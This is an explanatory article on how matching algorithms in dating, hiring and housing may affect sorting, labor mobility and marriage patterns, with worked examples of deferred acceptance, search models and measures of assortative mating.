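# How dating, hiring and housing algorithms change social institutions, and how that change is measured

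## What is an algorithmic matching market, and what does it mean for an institution to change slowly?

A matching market is a market in which price alone does not determine who is matched with whom, because each side must also choose the other. A person can take a job at the advertised salary only if the employer also wants them, and dating also requires both people to choose each other. For most of history, people found partners, jobs and homes through friends, relatives, newspapers and chance. Since the mid-1990s, much of this searching has moved to websites and apps that run matching algorithms, which are computed rules that select or rank the people, jobs or homes a user sees, or that assign one side to the other outright.

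It is harder to tell whether these algorithms have changed anything lasting than to count the people who use them. Every society has persistent patterns, much older than the internet, in who marries whom, in how workers move between employers, occupations and places (labor mobility), and in who lives near whom. In social science, sorting means the degree to which similar people end up together, and assortative mating means sorting in marriage.

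Dating is the plainest case of a market where both sides choose. *Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) compares a dating site with Netflix. Netflix only has to find films the viewer will like, whereas a dating site has to find someone who will like the user back. In hiring, *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) describes Platsbanken, the job board of the Swedish public employment service, where employers post vacancies, job seekers apply, and employers then screen the applicants. Landlords choose too, although renting a home looks closer to an ordinary purchase. *Housing Search in the Age of Big Data* (Boeing, Besbris and colleagues, 2020) reports that many landlords on Craigslist, the American classified-ads site, set conditions on proof of income, eviction history or criminal record, so a tenant who can pay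 the rent may still be turned down.

### Four kinds of matching algorithm

The simplest kind is search with filters, where the user sets conditions and the program removes every option that fails them. The results depend on which conditions the company offers. Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026) checked eleven American dating platforms by hand in 2022 for *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*. Nine let users filter by race or ethnicity, though three of those nine offered this only to paying subscribers, and ten let users filter by education. Tinder offered neither filter, so users with strong preferences about race or education had to apply them one profile at a time.

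A recommender ranks options for a person, who then chooses freely. The early dating websites ranked people largely by their answers to questionnaires. eHarmony asked 258 questions (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026, *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*), and other sites also used browsing behavior. The phone apps that followed dropped the long questionnaires and put pictures first. Users see one profile at a time and swipe right to like it or left to pass, so the order of the profiles matters more than it would on a page of results.

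Le Barbanchon and colleagues built a recommender for Platsbanken, and its workings are typical. The program starts from a large table with a row for each job seeker, a column for each vacancy, and in each cell the number of times that person clicked on that advertisement. It then gives every job seeker *i* a list of 128 numbers, *x*, and every vacancy *j* a list of 128 numbers, *y*. The score for a pair is the sum of the products:

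score(*i*, *j*) = *x*<sub>i1</sub>*y*<sub>j1</sub> + *x*<sub>i2</sub>*y*<sub>j2</sub> + … + *x*<sub>i128</sub>*y*<sub>j128</sub>

The program adjusts these numbers until the scores are near 1 where a person clicked and near 0 where they did not. It gives clicks more weight, because a missing click may only mean that the person never saw the advertisement. Two people who opened the same nursing vacancies end up with similar numbers, and each is then shown vacancies that only the other had opened. The researchers could not use records of anyone's previous jobs, because authorities usually interpret European data-protection law as ruling that out for everyday operation. The score therefore predicts what a job seeker will click on but not whether the employer will want them, although a match depends on both.

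Screening scores help employers and landlords choose among applicants. Hiring software may score each application based on a résumé or a test, and tenant-screening companies sell landlords scores based on credit and court records. An employer or landlord who sets a cutoff in effect rejects everyone who scores below it, and applicants seldom see their scores.

With all three of these, people still make the final choice, one pair at a time. A clearinghouse is a central system that instead collects ranked lists from both sides and computes the assignment, which participants have usually agreed beforehand to accept. New doctors in the United States get their hospital training posts this way.

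### How a clearinghouse reaches a stable match

The standard method is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose that three applicants, Ana, Ben and Chloe, want posts at three hospitals, City, Harbor and Valley. Each hospital has one post and a recruiter who ranks the applicants. Everyone submits a list:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
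|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | City | Valley | Harbor |
| Ben | City | Harbor | Valley |
| Chloe | Harbor | Valley | City |
| City's recruiter | Chloe | Ana | Ben |
| Harbor's recruiter | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| Valley's recruiter | Ana | Chloe | Ben |

The program now works through the lists as if the applicants were applying in rounds.

1. Ana and Ben apply to City, and Chloe applies to Harbor. City's recruiter ranks Ana above Ben, so City holds Ana and turns Ben away. Harbor holds Chloe. Neither hospital has hired anyone yet.
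2. Ben applies to his second choice, Harbor. Harbor's recruiter ranks him above Chloe, so Harbor holds Ben and lets Chloe go.
3. Chloe applies to her second choice, Valley, which has no one and holds her. Nobody is left without a post, and only at this point do the assignments become final: Ana at City, Ben at Harbor, Chloe at Valley.

This match is stable, meaning that no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to the match they got. Ana has her first choice. Ben would prefer City, but City's recruiter prefers Ana. Chloe would prefer Harbor, but Harbor's recruiter prefers Ben. The process gives a stable match for lists of any length. If an applicant prefers another post to the one she got, she must have applied to it earlier and lost it to someone its recruiter ranked higher, and the recruiter only ever replaces an applicant with one ranked higher still. The process must also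 end, because no applicant applies to the same post twice.

Deferral makes the matching stable. If the hospitals had made permanent hires in the first round, City would have hired Ana, Harbor would have hired Chloe, and Ben would have gone to Valley. Ben and Harbor's recruiter would both have had reason to break their agreements and make one with each other.

The match also depends on which side makes the offers. If the recruiters do, City asks for Chloe, Harbor for Ben and Valley for Ana, and the process ends after one round because each person has one offer. That match is stable too, but Chloe gets her last choice and Ana her second. In general, the side that makes the offers gets the best outcome it could have in any stable match. So the designer of a clearinghouse can change who works where by choosing which side makes the offers, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

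Clearinghouses need participants who can rank their options in advance and will abide by the result. Doctors applying for training posts can do both. Most people looking for a spouse cannot rank candidates they have not met, and they would be unlikely to agree to a binding match. Dating, most hiring and most renting therefore rely on filters, recommenders and scores, which do not guarantee stable matches.

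### Fast and slow institutions

Here, an institution is a lasting, shared pattern of behavior, such as whom people regard as marriageable or which neighborhoods a family will consider. These patterns are more than private tastes because people hold one another to them. For example, parents approve or disapprove of a match, and their children know in advance that they will.

In *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions*, the economist Gérard Roland divides institutions by how they change. Political institutions can change in large steps, almost overnight, because some person or body has the power to change them. Social norms usually change slowly and continuously, in small steps. Roland says this is mainly because nobody can change a norm by decree, and adds that many norms are rooted in religions whose basic teachings have changed little in centuries. Law falls somewhere between, since a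 legislature can rewrite a statute in a day but enforcement depends on whether people accept it. Roland notes that norms sometimes change quickly, as when tolerance for cigarettes collapsed.

He compares the two kinds to an earthquake, in which pressure along a fault (the norms) builds slowly and steadily until the landscape above it (the political rules) shifts all at once. He says fast-moving institutions can also affect how slow-moving ones change.

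Roland was writing about economic growth and why Western institutions so often failed when governments transplanted them elsewhere, but his distinction between fast-moving and slow-moving institutions applies fairly well to dating companies. A company's rules are fast-moving, since its managers can remove a race filter in an afternoon, but they cannot decide whom their users would introduce to their families. The two also influence each other, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A company may offer a race filter because its customers already want one, so a link between the filter and later marriages is little evidence of which caused which.

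A second reason marriage changes slowly is that most existing marriages continue from one year to the next. The United States had about 135 million married people in 2020, and fewer than 2% of married couples divorce in a year (Rosenfeld, 2025, *Singleness and The Pandemic Dating Recession*). Even if the pattern of new couples changed suddenly, the population of existing couples would take decades to reflect it fully.

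### How much has moved online

The way couples meet has changed quickly by these standards. The main evidence is an American survey, How Couples Meet and Stay Together, which Rosenfeld and his collaborators first ran in 2009 and repeated with new respondents in 2017. Respondents, who could be married to their partner, living with them or neither, wrote out the story of how they met, and coders sorted the stories into categories that may overlap. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 2% of different-sex couples who met in 1995 met online, compared with 39% of those who met in 2017. The share who met through friends fell from 33% to 20% over the same years, and meeting online overtook meeting through friends in about 2013. Same-sex couples shifted to meeting online much earlier, and about 65% of those who met in 2017 met that way.

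The share of different-sex couples who met online rose unevenly. It seemed to have leveled off at about 22% in the 2009 data, but then smartphones spread, and phone apps accounted for at least half of the growth between 2010 and 2017.

Other published figures differ widely, mostly because they count different couples. The 39% covers different-sex couples who first met in 2017. Interviewing ended on August 1 that year, so these couples had known each other for about seven months at most. Some sources give a figure of nearly 50% for 2017, which matches neither the different-sex nor the same-sex couples in the survey. Combining the two groups would give a figure close to 50% only if about a third of new couples were same-sex.

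Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026), in *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, put the share of couples who met online at over 40% by 2021. They also count different-sex couples by the year they met, but they add the later rounds of the survey, which are small. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2023), in *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017 (HCMST 2017)*, list 3,510 respondents in 2017, of whom 2,107 answered again in 2020 and 1,722 in 2022. No one new joined, so a couple that met after 2017 appears only if one of these people had found a new partner. A year-by-year analysis by the pseudonymous blogger nuancepill found that the online share dropped to 23–24% in the two years after 2017, then jumped to 66% for 2020 and 58% for 2021. Those last two figures are based on fewer than forty couples, who met during a pandemic that had closed the bars. The headline figure therefore depends heavily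 on how an analyst smooths the series. Daily Citizen's *Most American Couples Meet Online, Survey Shows* uses the same survey to report that more than 50% of couples met online in 2021.

"Online" also includes social media, games and forums, not only dating apps. Daily Citizen reports that Rosenfeld told *The Atlantic* the share meeting on dating apps has stayed at 25% to 30% since 2017. Similarly, in a separate August 2022 survey analyzed by nuancepill, 26% of people who had met their partner in the past year had done so through online dating, as had 30% of those who had met one to three years earlier. A matching algorithm may therefore have brought together probably a quarter to a third of new couples, and the broader online share is higher by an uncertain amount.

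The share is lower still when all existing couples are counted. One in ten partnered adults met through a dating site or app, according to a Pew Research Center finding cited in Deseret News (2024). That figure includes people who married in the 1970s, so it does not conflict with the others.

Boeing and colleagues cite the American Housing Survey, in which, for the first time, more urban renters had found their current home through online platforms than through any other channel. Online platforms were therefore the most common channel, though not necessarily the one most renters used.

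Online coverage is most complete for job vacancies, at least in Sweden. Le Barbanchon and colleagues counted 92,858 open jobs on Platsbanken in the last quarter of 2019, about 96% of the 96,569 that Eurostat reported for the whole country. Few countries have a free public job board with that kind of coverage. The 96% describes where jobs were advertised, while the figures for couples and renters come from people reporting how they found their partner or home. An employer can advertise a job online and still fill it through a personal contact.

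## How could a matching algorithm change who ends up with whom, and why might it not?

Someone who finds a partner or a job through an app might have found a similar one without it, but later and with more effort. Whether the app changes the outcome depends partly on what people do with the effort it saves them. Economists study this with search models, in which a person looks at options one at a time and decides when to stop. Each look has a search cost, which is the time, money and attention it takes.

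### Cheaper search makes people more selective

Suppose a searcher rates every option between 0 and 1, with all ratings equally likely, and looking at each option lowers their payoff by *c* on the same scale. The best plan is to accept the first option rated above a threshold *R*, which measures how selective the searcher is.

To find *R*, imagine that the searcher already holds an option worth exactly *R*. The next one will beat it with probability 1 − *R*, and by (1 − *R*)/2 on average when it does, so one more look is worth (1 − *R*)²/2. At the right threshold, that gain just equals the cost of looking:

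(1 − *R*)²/2 = *c*

Now suppose an app cuts *c* from 0.02 to 0.005.

| | *c* = 0.02 | *c* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold *R* | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Chance that a given option is good enough | 20% | 10% |
| Average number of looks | 5 | 10 |
| Average quality of the accepted option | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Total cost of searching | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The searcher gets a better option and spends half as much finding it, but each meeting is half as likely to end in a match. If the app leads people to look twice as often, they pair up as fast as before, and a monthly count of new couples or hires would show no change. If they look four times as often, they pair up twice as fast.

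The effect is stronger in a matching market because the other side is choosing too. Suppose both people use the same threshold and their opinions of each other are unrelated. A look can lead to a match only if the other person also says yes, which happens with probability 1 − *R*, so the condition becomes (1 − *R*)³/2 = *c*. The same cut in cost raises *R* from 0.66 to 0.78, and the chance that a meeting ends in a match falls from about 12% to about 5%.

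### How sorting responds depends on what people want

*Marriage Market Sorting in the U.S.* (Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino, 2024) distinguishes horizontal preferences, where people want someone like themselves, from vertical preferences, where everyone ranks candidates the same way, as most people would by income.

The first case is horizontal preferences. Suppose the pool contains two equally large groups, and our searcher rates everyone as before but marks down members of the other group by 0.1, a mild preference. At a search cost of 0.02, the best threshold is about 0.76. The searcher accepts 24% of their own group and 14% of the other, so 37% of matches are between the groups. At a search cost of 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.86, the searcher accepts 14% and 4%, and only 21% of matches are between the groups. The preference is equally strong in both cases, but when searching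 is easier, people are more likely to keep looking than to accept someone from the other group.

However, apps also change whom people meet. Before the app, perhaps nine in ten of the people our searcher met came from their own group. At a search cost of 0.02, only about 5% of matches would have been between groups. An app that evens out the mix of groups in the pool raises that share to 37%, but the lower search cost brings it back down to 21%. Sorting still falls overall, though it would rise if the preference were stronger or the pool changed less.

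The effect of a more mixed pool of potential partners seems to depend on the trait. Goldman, Gracie and Porter (*Who Marries Whom*, 2026) compared Americans whose childhood neighborhoods happened to have more or fewer opposite-sex children of a similar age from other groups. More exposure led to more marriages between people from high-income and low-income families but had no detectable effect on marriages between Black and White people. In their model, residential segregation accounts for more than a third of marital sorting by class and less than 5% of sorting by race. Growing up near someone is very different from seeing their profile, but if the pattern carries over, an app that mixes the pool would increase marriage across class more than across race.

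A filter can undo the mixing entirely. If our searcher can hide the other group at no cost, the threshold at *c* = 0.005 returns to 0.90. In this model the threshold also equals the searcher's net payoff (in the table, 0.95 minus 0.05), so searching is worth 0.90 with the filter and 0.86 without it. The searcher will switch it on, and the share of matches between groups drops to zero, even though the preference is worth only 0.1. Most of the dating platforms that Hwang and colleagues checked offered such a filter for race. The result assumes that the filtered pool never runs out, which is unlikely for a small group or a small town.

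Vertical preferences need a different calculation, because people at the top can refuse everyone else. Suppose that men's and women's ranks are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, that everyone values a partner at the partner's rank, and that similar newcomers replace each couple who leave. Everybody would accept the person at the very top, who therefore faces the simple problem in the table and, at a cost of 0.02, accepts anyone ranked above 0.8. The people above 0.8 all accept one another, so they face the same problem and set the same threshold. The best of those below 0.8 can only choose among people ranked up to 0.8, so they accept anyone above 0.6, and the pattern repeats down the ranks. The population splits into five classes that marry among themselves. If the cost falls to 0.005, there are ten classes, each half as wide, so partners' ranks become more alike.

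The gains are uneven. The net payoff of someone ranked 0.95 rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Someone ranked 0.85 stays at 0.8, because people ranked above 0.9 no longer accept them and the savings on search only offset that loss.

In these examples people meet at random and then say yes or no. In the model by Cheremukhin and colleagues, people choose whom to aim for, and aiming more precisely takes more effort. With horizontal preferences, each person's favorite type also favors them, so they have few rivals and can aim narrowly, and sorting is strong. With vertical preferences, most people would be competing for the same few partners, so they spread their attention. Top-ranked people then match with partners of every rank, and the lowest-ranked seldom match at all. When Cheremukhin and colleagues cut the effort of searching to a third in a simulation based on the preferences they estimated for 1980,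 people became much more selective, and sorting by education, race and income all increased.

*Search Frictions, Sorting, and Matching in Two-Sided Markets*, a study of a dating platform, finds the opposite. It estimates users' preferences, then simulates the couples that would form under Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance, with no time or effort spent on search. The simulated couples are significantly less sorted than those the platform produced. Removing every obstacle to search makes each look easier, but it also lets everyone reach the whole pool, and in the two-group example the wider pool had the larger effect. That could explain why the two studies found opposite effects, though they also differ in their data and in how people meet.

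### Crowding and noisy profiles

Vertical preferences also create congestion. If a hundred men can each write to ten of a hundred women, and all of them rank the women alike, the same ten women receive a hundred messages each and at most ten couples form. When men knew only a few of the women, they happened to spread their attention more evenly. A recommender that learns from clicks, like the one Le Barbanchon and colleagues built for the Swedish job board, can make congestion worse, because popular options collect clicks and may then appear on more people's lists. Experiments can measure this crowding by giving advice to different shares of job seekers.

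Ershov and colleagues combine several of these forces in one search model of a dating platform. Inspecting a profile takes a user some effort, and liking it takes more. The user learns how good the match is only if the other person likes them back. The model has three settings that technology can change.

- **Search cost.** Cheaper inspection makes the platform more valuable to its users but lowers the chance of a match, for the reason in the first example.
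- **Pool size.** A larger pool helps at first because it offers more chances. But Ershov and colleagues assume that profiles become harder to weigh as their number grows, and that each user is less likely to be seen as rivals multiply. The value of searching therefore rises and then falls, while the chance of a match falls throughout.
- **Noise.** Noise is how widely the true quality of a match can differ from what the profile led the user to expect. More of it raises both the value of searching and the chance of a match. This seems odd until one notices that users keep a match that turns out well and drop one that turns out badly, so they gain from good surprises and lose little from bad ones.

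According to Ershov and colleagues, desktop dating sites made searching easier, enlarged the pool and reduced noise through long questionnaires. Phone apps made searching easier still and enlarged the pool again, but probably increased noise because they put pictures first. Because these changes have opposing effects, the model does not predict whether marriages should rise or fall, and Ershov and colleagues use it mainly to interpret their estimates, which differ between the two periods. A "match" in the model is also only a mutual like, not a marriage. The simulations also hold fixed, at 25%, the chance that someone who sees a user's profile will like it. If easier searching makes the other side more selective too, match rates would probably fall further than the simulations show.

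### Segregation without prejudice

Faster search can separate groups even when nobody prefers partners from their own group. *Search, Dating, and Segregation in Marriage* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) models people who care only about whether they are compatible with a partner and have to date to find out. The key assumption is that people learn more slowly about a partner from a different background, an idea taken from Edmund Phelps's 1972 theory of discrimination in hiring.

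In the model, a compatible couple eventually gets a clear sign of it and marries, while an incompatible couple never gets one. A couple still waiting grows gradually more pessimistic until one of them leaves. Suppose that half of all new couples are compatible, and that a compatible couple has a 10% chance of getting the sign in any given week if they share a background, but 5% if they do not. A week with a new partner then has a 5% chance of leading to marriage if the two share a background and a 2.5% chance if they do not. If it takes six months to meet somebody else, a couple from different backgrounds has good reason to keep going, but if somebody else is available by the next week, that week is better spent with a partner from one's own background.

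Antler and colleagues prove that every steady state of this market has some segregation, and that any change in meeting rates that leaves everyone better off increases it. As the time needed to meet someone approaches zero, marriages across backgrounds disappear. People also date more and more partners and spend less and less time with each, which Antler and colleagues connect with complaints that apps have made lasting relationships harder to start.

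They offer the theory as an explanation for why only about 19% of American newlyweds in 2020 had married someone of another race or ethnicity, even though 94% of Americans approve of interracial marriage. The model also predicts less segregation among people whom others find more attractive, and they note that intermarriage is more common among the more educated. But a slight preference for one's own group could also explain the gap between approval and behavior. In the earlier two-group example, a preference of 0.1 was enough to separate the groups, and people can approve of intermarriage in general while slightly preferring their own group for themselves.

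In the model, people segregate because they learn faster about partners from familiar backgrounds. Video calls or fuller profiles might help them judge partners from unfamiliar backgrounds, and if they learned about everyone equally fast, the model would no longer predict segregation for this reason. *Learning in the Marriage Market*, by Antler, Bird and Fershtman, treats finding people and learning about them as separate frictions, and Cheremukhin and colleagues describe the combined effect on sorting as ambiguous.

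### Why better search might leave the totals unchanged

The puzzle is clearest in the labor market, which has the longest records. When it is easier to match unemployed workers with vacancies, an economy should have fewer of both. Martellini and Menzio (2020), in *Declining Search Frictions, Unemployment, and Growth*, plotted American unemployment against vacancies from 1927 to 2018, a period that brought the telephone, the internet and the smartphone. Both rates swing with the business cycle, but the relationship between them was the same in 2018 as in the late 1940s.

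Two simple explanations are that search difficulties were never the main cause of unemployment, or that technology has not reduced them by much. Martellini and Menzio explore a third, in which workers and firms become more selective and cancel the gain. In the uniform example they cancelled only part of it, since people who looked four times as often paired up twice as fast. Martellini and Menzio find that match quality must follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail, for the whole gain to be cancelled. The share of options better than *z* is then proportional to 1/*z*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *a* sets how quickly the tail thins out. If *a* is 2, doubling the threshold leaves a quarter as many acceptable options, however high the threshold was. Workers who come across four times as many vacancies therefore double their threshold and find jobs at the old rate.

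Workers and firms must also be able to judge a match before they commit to it, and unemployment benefits and the cost of keeping a vacancy open must grow as fast as productivity. Under these conditions, better search raises productivity because people work in jobs that suit them better.

To measure how far search had improved, Martellini and Menzio compared the number of applications per vacancy over time. There were 24 in a survey of employers in the early 1980s, and 31 and 59 on two job sites around 2011. The midpoint of the later figures implies growth of 2.2% a year. They calculate that this would add 0.22 to 0.44 percentage points a year to productivity growth, depending on the value they assume for *a*. Productivity growth averaged 1.9%. The figures are rough because they compare a survey with job sites, and because applications also multiply when applying becomes easier, even if most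 of the extra ones are hopeless. Martellini and Menzio acknowledge that problem, but point out that the count understates the improvement if workers have become choosier about where they apply.

Their other paper, *Jacks of All Trades and Masters of One* (2020), also predicts that better search should do little for workers who are about equally productive in many jobs and a lot for specialists, whose productivity depends heavily on finding the right job. The paper finds that wages vary more and have grown faster in non-routine occupations than in routine ones. That is consistent with the theory, but computers replacing routine work would produce much the same pattern.

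In *Declining Search Frictions, Unemployment, and Growth Revisited*, Córdoba, Isojärvi and Li (2025) show that the Pareto distribution is sufficient for flat unemployment but not necessary, and they object that it implies infinite gains from eliminating search costs. If quality instead follows an exponential distribution, raising the threshold by a fixed amount always cuts the acceptable share by the same proportion. Selectivity can then still cancel the gain exactly, but productivity growth from better search eventually stops. Unemployment can also stay flat without a rise in selectivity if technology helps only one side, for example by making vacancies easier to advertise, because the number of meetings then runs into diminishing returns. So flat unemployment alone cannot show that selectivity rose or that productivity benefited.

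### Is attention the bottleneck?

Cheremukhin and colleagues propose that the main effort in search is working out which candidates would be suitable. Apps show people far more candidates, but people are no better at judging which ones would suit them.

Their model measures how narrowly people focus their search for a partner. Someone who spreads their attention evenly over four types of partner expends no effort. Concentrating on two of the types takes ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of effort, and concentrating on one takes ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Selectivity is the number of units people choose to expend, given the burden of each unit. In the simulation that cut this burden to a third, selectivity rose substantially. In American data from 1960 to 2021, overall selectivity did not rise, and Cheremukhin and colleagues conclude that the burden had not fallen.

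That inference is incomplete because the data identify only the ratio between the value of a match and the burden of a given amount of searching. If both that burden and the value of being married had fallen to a third of their earlier levels, the ratio would be unchanged. Some fall in the value of being married is plausible, now that more women can support themselves, though nothing suggests it would have fallen in the same proportion as the burden of searching.

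The two explanations also use "selectivity" differently. Martellini and Menzio use it for the lowest match quality that a worker and a firm will accept, where quality is specific to that pair. Cheremukhin and colleagues use it for how unevenly people spread their attention over types defined by income, skill, age, education and race. A woman who holds out for a man with her sense of humor has raised her threshold, but census data will not show it unless humor goes along with one of those five traits. Flat marriage patterns therefore count against the selectivity account only if people have become pickier about traits the census records, or about traits that go along with them.

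The most direct way to tell the two explanations apart would be to count how many candidates people seriously assess for each match, rather than how many they are shown. If selectivity cancels the gain, that number should have grown along with the pool, but if attention is the bottleneck, it should have stayed about the same while the pool grew. Applications per vacancy cannot distinguish these cases, because a recruiter who receives 59 applications may read only 20. Job sites and dating apps could distinguish them, since they can record which profiles or applications someone opened and for how long.

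If selectivity has risen, matches should also be better, so new hires should be more productive and better paid. They need not stay longer, because in Martellini and Menzio's model the standard for keeping a job rises along with the standard for taking one. If attention is the limit, better search technology should do little for pay. Martellini and Menzio cite a study by Bhuller, Kostøl and Vigtel, which used the gradual spread of broadband across Norway to estimate its effects on hiring. Broadband cut the average duration of vacancies by 7% and raised the wages of people hired out of unemployment by 3%. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on attention, at least in hiring, although broadband may also have raised wages by making workers more productive. Attention could still be the limit in marriage, because firms can hire more recruiters or buy screening software when applications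 pile up, and a person looking for a spouse mostly has no equivalent.

An experiment could test this within a single market by varying the number of candidates and the information about them separately. One group of recruiters would receive more applicants, and another would receive the usual number with verified work samples. If recruiters' attention is the bottleneck, only the second group should make better hires. If Martellini and Menzio are right, the first group should also make better hires and reject a larger share of its applicants.

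## How is a change in sorting or mobility measured?

An app that made people choosier about education would produce more couples in which both partners are graduates, but so would an expansion of universities, even if nobody's tastes changed. A measure of sorting has to separate these two causes. The usual measures do this in different ways, so economists using the same data can disagree about whether sorting has risen or fallen.

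Take 1,000 couples in a country where 30% of men and 30% of women hold degrees.

| | Wife has a degree | Wife has no degree |
|---|---|---|
| Husband has a degree | 200 | 100 |
| Husband has no degree | 100 | 600 |

The homogamy rate is the share of couples whose partners have the same level of education, here 800 of 1,000, or 0.80. The odds ratio compares the odds of having a graduate wife for husbands with and without a degree. These odds are 200 to 100, or 2, for husbands with a degree and 100 to 600, or 1/6, for husbands without one, so the odds ratio is 2 divided by 1/6, or 12. If education played no part in marriage, the odds ratio would be 1.

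Likelihood ratios compare the numbers of couples in the table with the numbers that random pairing would produce. Random pairing would match two graduates in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of couples, or 90. The table has 200, which is 2.2 times as many. Random pairing would also produce 490 couples in which neither partner has a degree, for a total of 580 same-education couples. The table has 800, which is 1.38 times as many.

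Suppose half of each sex hold degrees and the odds ratio is still 12. Multiplying the graduate row and then the graduate column by √3 does not change the odds ratio, because the factors cancel. Scaling the total back to 1,000 then gives 388 couples with two degrees, 388 with none, and 112 of each mixed kind.

| | 30% hold degrees | 50% hold degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Homogamy rate | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Odds ratio | 12 | 12 |
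| Graduate couples, relative to chance | 2.22 | 1.55 |
| All same-education couples, relative to chance | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Correlation between partners' education | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Depending on the row, sorting fell a little, stayed the same, fell a lot or rose. The homogamy rate fell because random matching produces 580 same-education couples per 1,000 in a population split 30/70 by education, but only 500 in one split 50/50. The ratio for all same-education couples rose for the same reason, since its denominator is the number of such couples expected by chance. The ratio for graduate couples fell largely because its maximum fell. Even if every graduate marries another, the ratio can't exceed 3.3 when 30% of people hold degrees, or 2 when 50% do.

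### Which measure to trust

*Changes in Marital Sorting* (Chiappori, Costa Dias and colleagues, 2025) lists properties that a sensible measure should have and checks which measures have them. One is that perfect sorting should get the highest score. The likelihood ratios lack this property. Suppose that in one generation 10% of each sex hold degrees and half of the graduates marry non-graduates. In a later generation, 50% hold degrees and every graduate marries a graduate. Sorting is now perfect, but the ratio for graduate couples has dropped from 5 to 2.

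The odds ratio passes all the basic tests, and so does the homogamy rate with a small adjustment for extreme cases. When a group grows and its new members marry in the same proportions as the old ones, the odds ratio stays the same, but the homogamy rate can change. Unlike the odds ratio, the homogamy rate for a country is the average of the rates for its regions, weighted by population.

The odds ratio for a combined population is not an average of the odds ratios for its parts, which matters for any technology that joins separate markets. If two towns are the same size, one with 90% graduates and the other with 10%, and people pair at random within each town, each town has an odds ratio of 1. The two towns together have an odds ratio of about 21, because almost everyone marries within their own town and the towns have very different shares of graduates. An algorithm that introduced people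 across the two towns could lower that figure without changing anyone's attitude to education.

The odds ratio is the better guide to whether people's choices have changed while universities expanded. It is equally reasonable to ask how many households contain two people with the same schooling, and the homogamy rate measures that.

### Has educational sorting risen?

American data follow much the same pattern as the invented example. Chiappori and colleagues compare couples with a partner born in the 1950s and couples with a partner born in 1970–75, observed at ages 35 to 44. The share of the women with a four-year degree rose from 26% to 42%, and the share of the men from 31% to 38%. If everyone is classed as a graduate or a non-graduate, their percentages imply that the homogamy rate fell from 0.79 to 0.77 and the ratio for graduate couples fell from 2.2 to 1.8, while the ratio for all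 same-education couples rose from 1.33 to 1.48. The odds ratio rose by about 0.6 from about 10, but the increase is not statistically significant once they correct for making thirty comparisons.

Eika, Mogstad and Zafar used likelihood ratios and concluded that sorting had risen overall but fallen among college graduates. Gihleb and Lang (2020), in *Educational Homogamy and Assortative Mating Have Not Increased*, attribute the fall among graduates to a ceiling on the ratio, which drops as more people earn degrees. If a quarter of people hold degrees and all of them marry each other, the ratio for graduate couples is 4. If half of people later hold degrees, a ratio of 4 would require every couple to consist of two graduates, which is impossible.

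Gihleb and Lang also distinguish homogamy from assortative mating in a stricter sense. If every woman married a man with exactly one year less schooling than she had, the more educated women would always have the more educated husbands, but the homogamy rate would be zero. They therefore use correlations too, and find no increase in sorting with five, six or twelve categories of education when the method corrects for ties in rank. A rank correlation that ignored ties did show an increase with five categories. Correlations can understate sorting when men and women differ in schooling. If 60% of men and 40% of women stop at high school, the correlation is only 0.67 even when couples are sorted as much as possible.

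The number of categories matters about as much as the formula. With two levels of education, 79% of the couples in the 1950s group are homogamous, but with five levels only 47% are. The direction of change can also differ. Between the two cohorts, the two-level rate fell by nearly two points while the five-level rate rose by 0.7. In Gihleb and Lang's data, by contrast, homogamy rose when all college graduates were grouped together and, if anything, fell when advanced degrees were separated out. Other traits require similar choices. Qian and Hu's *How couples meet and assortative mating in Canada* counts partners as the same age if they are no more than two years apart.

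No formula can remove this problem. Chiappori and colleagues prove that no complete ranking of marriage tables can both behave sensibly when the group sizes are fixed and give the same answer however one merges the categories. A small example shows why. It has 900 couples spread evenly over three levels of education, with 100 couples for each combination of husband's and wife's level.

| | Wife: school | Wife: college | Wife: postgraduate |
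|---|---|---|---|
| Husband: school | 100 → 90 | 100 → 110 | 100 |
| Husband: college | 100 → 110 | 100 | 100 → 90 |
| Husband: postgraduate | 100 | 100 → 90 | 100 → 110 |

Two valid ways of grouping education levels can give opposite results, even when the total number of people at each level stays the same. Suppose couples in which both partners stopped at school become rarer, and couples with two postgraduates become more common. An analyst who merges college with postgraduate will find that sorting has fallen, while one who merges school with college will find that it has risen.

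One response is to report changes at each educational boundary separately. In *Changes in Assortative Matching*, an earlier version of their 2025 paper, Chiappori, Costa Dias and Meghir concluded that sorting rose, particularly at the top of the education distribution. The 2025 version divides the top into bachelor's and postgraduate degrees. Sorting rose between people who attended college without finishing and people with a bachelor's degree, but the odds ratio between bachelor's and postgraduate degrees fell.

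The trend also depends on the years covered. Schwartz and Mare, in *Trends in Educational Assortative Marriage from 1940 to 2003*, found that homogamy fell from 1940 to 1960 and then rose until 2003. *Eight Decades of Educational Assortative Mating* (Hirschl, Schwartz and Boschetti, 2024) extended the series to 2020 and found that the rise stalled around 1990 and began to reverse in the 2000s, although a college degree was still the strongest barrier to intermarriage. According to Schwartz's figures in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The new marriage of unequals*, 44.5% of husbands and wives had the same broad level of education in 2020, down from more than 47% in the early 2000s. Petrova (2026), in *The decline of hypergamy*, describes a study by Julia Leesch and Jan Skopek of partnered American women aged 25 to 34. Using a coarser scale of three education levels, it found that homogamy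 rose from about 62% in 1960 to nearly 71% in 2000, then leveled off.

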